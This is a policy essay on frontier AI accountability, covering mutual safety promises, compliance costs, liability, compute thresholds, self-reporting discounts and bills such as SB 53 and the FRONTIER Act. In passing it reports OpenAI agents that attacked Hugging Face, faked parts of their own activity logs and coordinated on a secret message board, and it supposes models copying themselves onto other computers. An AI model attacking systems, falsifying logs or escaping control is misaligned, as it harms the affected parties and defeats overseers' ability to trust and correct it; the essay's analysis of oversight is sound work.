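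The accord does address one of the problems in the game, because all six companies made the same promises at the same time. They will probably keep most of them, since hiring an auditor is cheap and delays nothing. Keeping them will be harder when an auditor reports that a model isn't ready and the board has to choose between fixing the problem and releasing on time. According to Mascellino, the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

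### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can avoid a payoff of 1 by promising to keep its word only as long as its rival does. Suppose A makes such a promise and can respond quickly to what B does. B then gets 3 if it keeps its own promise, but only 2 if it breaks it, because A will break its promise too. B therefore keeps its promise even without the threat of a fine.

This works only if A can see what B is doing. If A notices a breach with probability d, B expects 4 − 2d from breaking its promise, so keeping it, which gives B 3, is better only when d is above one-half. If A also wrongly concludes with probability f that an honest B has cheated, d must be above one-half plus f. A's own promise must also be binding, because A could still get 4 by breaking it while B keeps its word.

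Anthropic's policy contains promises of this kind for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their safety or delay its own models. If it is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay until it can make such a case. If a rival merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

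The word "all" makes the main promise fragile. If five competitors each have an independent 90 percent chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether the condition applies.

The safeguards a company keeps while it waits to see what its rivals do are therefore very important. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if its rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals are strict. If every developer waits for proof that the others are being careful, they can all end up with weak safeguards even though each would have been willing to cooperate.

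The game may also understate how much developers want to keep their promises if their rivals do too. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. If they meant it, the outcome in which both companies keep their promises might be worth 5 to each rather than 3. Neither would then gain by cheating an honest rival, and reliable information would be enough without penalties. But such statements are easy to make, and accepting inspectors would be better evidence of what developers want.

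An evaluator that works inside several laboratories could tell each of them whether the others were complying without revealing anyone's secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, and the inspectors would also have to cover developers outside the agreement, including Chinese ones. American companies would need legal advice, since a private agreement between competitors to delay products could break antitrust law.

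### How governments can bind themselves

Developers also need to be able to trust what governments promise them. After the industry objected to longer periods in earlier drafts, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 limited its voluntary reviews to 30 days, according to Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026). That limit did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's export-control order. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, so even a sincere promise made in one is weak.

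A statute is stronger because changing it requires a new vote, and a contract can be stronger still. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress changed the rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. A government could agree by contract not to fine a developer on the basis of test results it shares voluntarily, but it should not promise to ignore a danger that those results reveal.

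Governments also need to make their threats believable. Officials may hesitate to punish a company that the economy or the military depends on, and threats will not deter a company that expects this. Giving several states the power to sue makes it harder for a developer to escape punishment by winning over one administration. Legislators can fix the response in advance, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. That requires a trigger officials can measure, but Anthropic had to rewrite its own threshold for automated research twice in four months, and most legislatures amend laws much more slowly.

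## Effects on innovation and competition

Accountability rules require even developers who do nothing wrong to write reports, admit auditors and sometimes wait. Critics argue that these burdens will mean fewer useful models, fewer start-ups and lost ground to China. Supporters reply that the burdens are small and that people will use AI more if they trust it. A report that takes a few people three months affects innovation very differently from an order that keeps a model off the market, but both sides tend to treat the effect as a single quantity.

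The table gives a rough judgement of how each mechanism affects a developer that tries to comply.

| | Compliance work | Delay | Legal uncertainty | Exposure of secrets | Exit of small firms | Movement abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | modest | little | little, if the required contents are clear | some, limited by redactions | unlikely with a size threshold | unlikely |
| **Audits** | moderate | some, if required before release | little for compliance audits | considerable | possible without a size threshold | unlikely |
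| **Fines** | none | some, if the rule is vague | large, if the rule is vague | little | possible, if fines ignore size | unlikely |
| **Liability** | legal bills and insurance | some | large | some, during lawsuits | possible, since tort law has no size threshold | unlikely |
| **Stop orders** | little | large | large without published criteria | some | possible for firms that build on the model | possible |

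Companies would gain little by moving to avoid most of these laws. To escape SB 53, for example, a company would have to stop serving Californians. Jon Iwry still warns in Wharton's *SB 53* that companies may leave California if they find the requirements too burdensome, and *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from the industry group American Innovators Network, predicted the same for New York. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, replies in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that Wall Street stayed after New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017. That is weak evidence, because banks have many other reasons to be in New York and nobody can count the firms that decided not to come. California's SB 27 would create a stronger reason to move, because a company might be able to shift its research elsewhere and keep its Californian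 customers if courts held that the state can't regulate research done outside it.

The worry about China is mostly that regulation will slow American developers down. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) take this worry seriously in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, but point out that China also regulates its own AI industry. SB 53 also covers Chinese developers that offer large enough models to Californians, though the state would struggle to collect a fine from them.

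### What compliance costs

Frontier developers don't publish what they spend on compliance, so the estimates come from outsiders, some of whom have taken sides in the debate. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, opposed the RAISE Act and asked several language models to read the draft and estimate the hours of work it would require. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter European rules, estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft, the toughest then under negotiation, in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed that each model would require five extra staff for at least three months, paid San Francisco salaries, plus documentation and outside evaluations. The table converts Rinehart's hours to dollars at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour.

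| Rule | Estimated cost | Share of the developer's money |
|---|---|---|
| **RAISE Act (June 2025 draft), first year** | 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $214,000 to $562,000 | 0.04 to 0.11 percent of $500 million in revenue |
| **RAISE Act (June 2025 draft), each later year** | 280 to 1,600 hours, or $56,000 to $320,000 | 0.01 to 0.06 percent of $500 million in revenue |
| **EU draft, model trained with 10^26 operations** | about €1.4 million | 0.07 percent of a €2 billion investment |
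| **EU draft, model trained with 10^24 operations** | about €0.8 million | 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment |

None of these figures is precise. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* reports that Rinehart tried the same method on a California privacy regulation. The official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while two language models gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours and a third gave 90 to 250. New York has since dropped the draft's audits, which should make its law cheaper, but has added fees to fund its new office. The European estimate predates the final AI Act and the Code of Practice. But even if it is ten times too low, compliance would cost less than 1 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires no audit, so it probably costs a large developer no more than the New York draft would have.

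*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, in which complying with the EU AI Act could make up 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. These estimates are for individual AI systems, not frontier models. The best argument for exempting small developers is that a compliance cost of €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

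The estimates mostly cover paperwork and testing and leave out much of the cost of making a model safer. That cost can be far larger when the state sets the standard. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research estimating that quality-assurance rules account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel in nuclear plants. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting developers choose their own safeguards. California's November report recommends a minimum standard set by the state, which would be more useful but could be much more expensive.

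AI may soon do much of the compliance paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier, who lean towards opposite sides of the debate over regulation, suggest that a law could take effect only once AI tools can do the tasks it requires for less than a set cost. This would suit incident forms and documentation, but safety checks less so, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs. It would also delay the law until AI is more capable, and therefore possibly more dangerous.

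Industry groups often object to the cost of following different rules in every state. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce gives the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines. Frontier AI laws place no duties on coffee shops, so the objection is stronger against other state AI laws. Wharton counts more than 100 of these in 38 states within a year, most of them about consumer protection and bias. The three state frontier laws are similar enough for a large developer to reuse most of its documents.

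### Delay and uncertainty

Delay costs developers far more than paperwork does. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion in revenue gained $50 million by skipping a two-week step, roughly 90 times Rinehart's highest first-year estimate. At the same rate, a 30-day government review would cost it about $107 million. Users would also lose whatever benefit the model would have brought them during the review.

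The clearest delays of 2026 came from the federal government and from a developer's own caution. The Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to CSIS, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. No disclosure law required these measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several major models since SB 53 took effect, and investors paid record sums for Anthropic's shares. SB 53 hasn't stopped frontier development, but nobody can observe how quickly these companies would have moved without it.

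Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 because it might slow AI development and leave more time for safety research. They see a month's delay as a benefit that comes at the cost of lost revenue, so evidence that the bill slows companies down would not count against it in their view.

Legal uncertainty can delay a model's release even when no one has ordered a delay. Rinehart asks why a developer whose model has passed an independent audit should also have to meet a "reasonableness" standard, as the RAISE draft required. The standard covers whether the developer's plan was adequate, which a compliance audit doesn't, but it leaves a developer that has passed every check unsure whether a court will agree with its judgement.

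### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The most striking evidence that a digital regulation suppressed new products concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as sharply, which suggests that the missing apps included some that users would have valued. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

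Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google caused much of the drop in apps on its store. Google had begun its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps around the same time, and the store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. By comparison, Apple's store, which was also subject to the GDPR, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before the law. Janßen and colleagues had considered whether changes in Google's policies explained the drop, but thought the timing didn't fit.

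Kollnig and Binns seem right that the one-third figure is too high, since the study can't distinguish developers who gave up from those Google removed. But the law probably had some effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

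Frontier AI laws are narrower than the GDPR, which applied to hobbyists as well as to Google and restricted the data that many apps relied on for advertising income. SB 53 exempts everyone below its computing threshold and doesn't restrict how developers make money. The GDPR study is therefore a much better guide to what could happen if a legislature applied audits or strict duties to every AI start-up than to the effects of laws like SB 53.

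### Liability and invention

Liability can discourage research, but it can also encourage it, because a company that pays for injuries has a reason to invent safer products. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in 1993 with data on large American companies from the 1980s. Companies that spent more on liability insurance also did more research relative to their size, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15 percent at the average level of liability costs but reduced it at very high levels, presumably because some products were no longer worth developing.

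The study compared different companies rather than following a change in the law, so part of the pattern may have another cause. Makers of complicated products, for example, may both do more research and face more lawsuits. It is also unclear where frontier developers would fall on this curve. The $100 billion developer in the earlier example expects to pay only $10 million a year for a possible trillion-dollar disaster. That is tiny compared with a frontier research budget, so catastrophic liability alone seems unlikely to be high enough to reduce research, though many chatbot lawsuits together could cost much more.

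Galasso and Luo found that liability reduced innovation in medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Other suppliers earned very little from implants and faced a large risk of similar lawsuits, so many stopped selling to implant makers. Patents for medical implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits, then fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. Innovation in the suppliers' own materials did not fall measurably. Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

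AI has a similar structure, and Galasso and Luo name it as a field where the same thing could happen. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses might block medical uses if it could be left to compensate patients when a small health start-up goes bankrupt. Losing access would hurt the start-up far more than the developer. But DuPont neither designed the implants nor controlled how they worked, whereas a frontier developer decides how its model behaves and what safeguards it has. An exemption like the 1998 one would make sense when the start-up caused the harm through careless use. It would be a mistake when an agent escapes its developer's control, because the developer is best placed to prevent that.

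*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits. The litigation typically lasted seven years, and the defendants introduced new products about 40 percent more slowly in the affected categories. They did not slow down in other categories or file fewer patents, and their later products caused fewer and less severe injuries. These findings are encouraging but may not apply to frontier AI. A device company can keep selling pacemakers while it defends its hip implants, whereas a frontier developer may have one main model that serves every customer. Seven years of litigation would also span many generations of AI.

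### How size thresholds misfire

Thresholds are the main reason frontier AI laws need not drive out small firms the way the GDPR may have. O'Keefe and Frazier note that training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023, so any company that could build one could also afford to write a safety framework. But computing power is getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. CSIS cites a May 2026 count of three known models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, concludes that regulators must either handle many covered models or keep raising the threshold.

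Better algorithms create the opposite problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes training after a model's main run. SB 53 counts that training too, so the law probably didn't require model reports for most of the Claude models released in its first year. McCandlish also blamed the computing threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. He may be right, but Anthropic doesn't know how much computing power OpenAI used, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident could by itself explain why the law didn't cover the attack.

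Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. That would help only briefly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 15 months. Models with the same abilities would then fall below the lower threshold, while a growing number of ordinary models would exceed it.

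*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. If McCandlish is right, some frontier models are much closer to the threshold than that. Sacks's concern about small developers is still sound when computing power is the only test, but it is much weaker when a law adds a financial test, as AB 1 does for research spending.

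A spending test is harder to apply than a revenue test, because officials have to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier research spending. But it covers well-funded laboratories with few sales, and unlike a computing threshold, it keeps working when algorithms improve. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would cover models that cost over $5 million in computing power, but only from developers that spent over $100 million on such models in the past year. The bill could cover a cheap, powerful model like DeepSeek's R1 while exempting a start-up that trains a similar one on a small budget.

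Every threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to get around the EU AI Act's requirements while obeying its letter. A developer might split its research between two companies or stop training slightly early. Such avoidance would hardly be worthwhile at the costs estimated for duties like SB 53's, but it might be if crossing the threshold brought embedded evaluators or a limit on research.

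Governments therefore have to keep the thresholds up to date. LawAI warned California that a computing threshold could become too broad and too narrow at the same time. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, while California's legislature has to pass a new law to cover one. The European approach covers dangerous models below the threshold faster but gives small developers less certainty about whether they are exempt.

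### Open-weight developers

Open-weight developers can comply with disclosure rules as easily as other developers can. Liability is harder for them to manage, because they can't monitor how people use copies of their models or fix a flaw in every copy. They may also earn little from a model that thousands of other companies use, and so have less money for lawsuits or insurance.

In 2024 Meta withheld its open, image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about data protection rather than catastrophic risk, so it shows that unclear rules may lead a developer to withhold a model, but not how a developer would react to a law like SB 53.

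Open models matter for competition because start-ups can build on them without depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. A law that deterred developers from releasing them would strengthen the largest closed laboratories. A size threshold exempts most open developers but still covers the most capable open models. Developers that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to test it before they publish it.

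### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of supporting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Politico obtained a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

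It is reasonable to suspect a company that writes its own regulations of seeking protection from competitors, and large companies do find fixed costs easier to bear. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models just below the current threshold. Other incumbents also showed little sign of wanting such protection. Wharton lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that warned against state AI laws in 2025. A reporting duty that costs around half a million dollars seems unlikely to shut out a company able to spend $100 million on a model.

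Heavier accountability mechanisms, such as a $20 billion reserve requirement, could harm competition. If the law required an audit before each release, the largest developers might book the few qualified evaluators months ahead, and smaller developers would have to wait. A secret government clearance process is probably the worst for competition, since a company with White House connections might get a decision sooner.

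Supporters of regulation argue that rules can make competition healthier. Bores describes a company that spends six months testing a model and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The first company then cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. A minimum standard for both companies would work like the penalty in the earlier game between two developers. Gounardes and Bores (2025) add in a press release, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had signed the EU Code voluntarily. Those signatures are good evidence that large developers can live with such duties, but little evidence of what a small developer could afford.

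It is plausible that accountability increases adoption by building trust, but there is much less evidence for this. A hospital may be more willing to buy an AI agent if an independent auditor has examined the developer's controls, or it may care mainly about price and accuracy and never read a safety framework. Wharton expects investors and customers to start asking companies below the thresholds for similar safeguards. Those companies would then bear some of the cost of laws that exempt them, but they might also win customers who would otherwise have bought only from a famous laboratory.

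## Combining duties, penalties and remedies

Every frontier AI law combines several mechanisms, and how well each one works depends on the others. Disclosure and audits uncover breaches, and penalties give companies a reason to care about being caught. Suppose a state catches 5 percent of broken safety promises and fines each one $1 million. The expected penalty for breaking a promise is then $50,000. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 40 percent, the expected penalty rises by $350,000, which a large developer would barely notice. With a fine of $100 million, the same audits would raise the expected penalty by $35 million.

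The mechanisms can also work against each other. A developer that investigates a strange entry in its logs creates documents that a prosecutor can later demand, so a larger fine gives it more reason not to investigate. Reporting the problem to the state is riskier still. If the fine is 100 and the state catches 10 percent of violators, a company that confesses pays 100, while one that keeps quiet pays 10 on average. If the fine rises to 1,000, the average amount a company saves by keeping quiet grows from 90 to 900.

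### A discount for companies that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a state can obtain these reports without giving up deterrence. The state keeps the fine of 100 for violators it catches, but charges those who report themselves slightly less than the expected fine of 10, say 9.9. A company that has broken the rule then pays less on average if it reports itself. A company considering a violation expects to pay 9.9 instead of 10, so the rule deters almost as well as before. The state also saves the cost of investigating companies that have confessed and can start limiting the damage sooner.

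The right discount for self-reporting depends on the share of violators the state would have caught anyway, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose the full fine is 100 and violators who report themselves pay 9.9. If the state would catch 5 percent, a violator who stays silent expects to pay only 5, so nobody reports. If it would catch 40 percent, everybody reports, but they pay 9.9 instead of an expected 40, which cuts the expected fine by about three-quarters. Audits and whistleblowers help here too, because a state that catches 40 percent of violators can charge self-reporters almost 40 and they will still report.

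The discount also has to end once discovery is likely. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. By then OpenAI had much less left to hide, so the state would have gained little from leniency. A discount for reporting within days of the first sign of trouble might have led OpenAI to report the irregular activity it detected in May.

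A company will also consider who else can use its report against it. A 90 percent discount on a California fine gives it little reason to report if the report leads to a much larger fine in New York. To prevent this, the states and the federal government would have to agree to honour each other's discounts. Extending the protection to lawsuits by injured people would be much harder to justify, because those people would lose compensation so that the state could get information.

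SB 53 offers no such discount. A court could lower a fine because a company reported promptly, but a company can't count on that when deciding whether to report. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long had a programme that reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use the programme if the agency had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if it offered immunity from prosecution.

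### How aviation collects its near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could safely fly. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who sees or makes a mistake can report it to NASA. Its analysts may phone for details. They then remove the names, add the account to a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. NASA has received more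 than two million reports.

The FAA gives pilots a good reason to report their own violations. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. It can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

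Frontier AI developers could copy much of this. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment could describe the mistake to a body with no power to punish anyone, and other laboratories could check their own systems for the same fault. Anonymity would be harder to protect, because there are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who followed the news would have recognized OpenAI in a report about hundreds of agents sharing a secret message board. The body might have to publish only the technical fault.

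Leniency for whole companies is easier to abuse. The FAA also waives fines for airlines that disclose a violation and correct it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them while it finished the inspections. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. An AI developer should therefore get a discount only if it stops the dangerous practice, and someone other than the official who granted the discount should check that it has stopped.

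### Choosing between regulation and liability

Self-reporting matters most where the state sets rules in advance. For some harms, it may be better to let victims sue than to set detailed rules. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four tests for choosing between the two approaches. The table applies them separately to everyday harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, and to catastrophes.

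| Shavell's test | When it favours liability | Everyday harm from AI | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knows more** | the company understands the risk better than a regulator does | liability | mostly liability |
| **Who can pay** | the company could pay for all the harm | liability | regulation |
| **Who escapes suit** | victims can usually identify and sue the company | mostly liability | regulation |
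| **What each costs to run** | accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | liability | regulation is affordable |

Liability is fairly clearly the better tool for everyday harms. Thousands of companies build AI into their products, too many for a regulator to inspect, and a customer who loses files usually knows whom to blame. Liability is less reliable for catastrophes, because even the richest developer might be unable to pay for the damage, and investigators might never trace an engineered virus to a particular model. Regulation is normally expensive because the regulator has to watch every company, including the careful ones, but it costs much less when there are only a few companies to watch.

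The knowledge test is the main argument against regulating catastrophic risk. An official who prescribed a particular safeguard would often choose the wrong one. But disclosure and audits can narrow the gap in knowledge between regulators and developers, whereas no similar measure would enable a company to pay for the damage from a pandemic. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as secret intelligence on which groups are seeking biological weapons. A regulator that receives incident reports from every laboratory may notice a pattern that no single laboratory could see.

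Shavell thought a government could use both regulation and liability. In a companion article from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he showed that the required standard should then be lower than under regulation alone. The standard stops the worst carelessness, and the threat of lawsuits pushes companies with unusually dangerous activities to do more. For example, a law could require every frontier developer to run certain tests and leave courts to decide whether a developer with a particularly capable model should have run others. This works only if meeting the standard isn't a complete defence in court.

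### Escalation

A regulator also has to decide how harshly to enforce the rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend an enforcement pyramid that starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company doesn't cooperate, moving through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, because a company that knows it could lose its licence has good reason to respond to a letter. Companies that want to comply get help rather than a fine, so they have less reason to hide their problems.

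SB 53 gives California almost no range of escalating sanctions. Legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Legislature staff analysis of the bill's late amendments, and the act gives the state no power to stop a model. In June 2026 the federal government, by contrast, had the power to take Anthropic's models off the market, but it had very few measures between that and a voluntary testing programme.

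The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has more steps. A government-licensed verifier reports on each of the largest developers at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can order extra assessments. The penalty for breaching the bill's duties is up to $1 million a day. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it. The penalty for defying that order is up to $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

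The bill, however, sets no fine for falling below its acceptable level of safety, which it defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet its duty to respond to the verifier's recommendations by writing that it intends to do nothing. The government could then force a change only if the developer had broken another rule or the danger was imminent. The Under Secretary could partly fix this by writing strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, since developers must comply with their frameworks.

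Escalation also takes time, so it suits a company that keeps filing thin reports much better than a model that is copying itself onto other computers. In an emergency, a regulator must be able to use its strongest sanctions immediately. And a regulator that prefers persuasion may grow too close to the companies it regulates. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the same right to sue. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act goes that far. A watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain, but only government lawyers can sue for the penalties.

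### Safe harbors

A safe harbor gives a company legal protection if it meets stated conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have done something similar for AI. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

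Legislators removed this protection before the bill passed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, by June 2026 the standards were voluntary, and the bill provided only that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

The table shows how full protection can affect a developer's choices. All figures are in millions of dollars a year, and the certifier requires only the basic precautions.

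| Developer's choice | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Developer's total cost, paying for all harm | Developer's total cost, with protection once certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No precautions** | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Basic precautions** | 15 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| **Basic and extra precautions** | 20 | 8 | 28 | 20 |

A developer that pays for all the harm takes the extra precautions, because that gives it the lowest total cost, $28 million. Adding the safe harbor makes this well-functioning liability system worse, because the developer then takes only the basic precautions and leaves victims with $20 million of harm.

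Suppose instead that the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, as it might with catastrophic risks. Taking no precautions would then cost it $4 million, so it won't spend $15 million on a certificate to avoid that cost. A safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so it gives developers the least incentive to guard against the risks that frontier AI laws are meant to address. It would work better if legislators first increased liability, through large fines or punitive damages for near misses, and then exempted certified developers from those extra sums but not from compensating victims.

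The federal proposals protect the verifiers instead of the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies.

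Without immunity, few organisations might apply for a licence, because a small evaluator can't insure itself against a trillion-dollar claim. But immunity also removes one of the verifier's reasons to be careful. The main one left is the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored it. That rule is sensible for ordinary failures, but losing a licence is a mild penalty for approving a model that goes on to kill people.

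### Disclosure first, rules later

A legislature can also introduce the mechanisms in stages, first requiring companies to disclose what they do about risk, then using what it learns to write substantive rules. In the Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as this kind of law. They say that it should not be the final step in governing advanced AI, and that California will need to gather more information on serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

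The approach needs a way to turn evidence into rules, and SB 53 has only a weak one because the legislature must vote again to add any new duty. The reports that SB 53 requires had little to do with California's move from disclosure to proposed substantive rules, which took little more than a year. The first annual summaries are due in January 2027, after Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, and most of the evidence behind the bill came from other sources.

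Some of the industry has moved in the same direction. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in June that it was time to "go beyond transparency", with mandatory testing and a power to block unsafe models, as regulators do with aircraft.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and require a yearly review of them. This would let evidence shape the rules much faster. However, the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so the most urgent change may be to lower the computing threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

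### Five packages compared

| | **California SB 53** | **California AB 1 (a bill)** | **EU AI Act and Code** | **FRONTIER Act (a bill)** | **Great American AI Act (a draft)** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | the developer | the developer, with added state requirements | the developer, within criteria set by the Act and the Code | the developer, above a federal minimum | the developer, above a federal minimum |
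| **Required outside check** | none | state-assigned evaluators | outside evaluators, with exceptions | yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | licensed verifiers, twice a year |
| **Must report loss of control without injury** | only if the model's deception shows a greater catastrophic risk | yes | sometimes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | yes, within 72 hours | yes, within 15 days |
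| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | not in the sponsor's summary | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying a stop order | $1 million a day |
| **Who can stop a model** | nobody, under the act itself | Office of Emergency Services | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | a court, by injunction |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that the Great American AI Act's fines may be less strict than the states', because the Act would cap fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while a state could in theory punish several violations on the same day. But the Act's fines seem more likely to be stricter, because a court might well count a long breach under SB 53 as a single violation.

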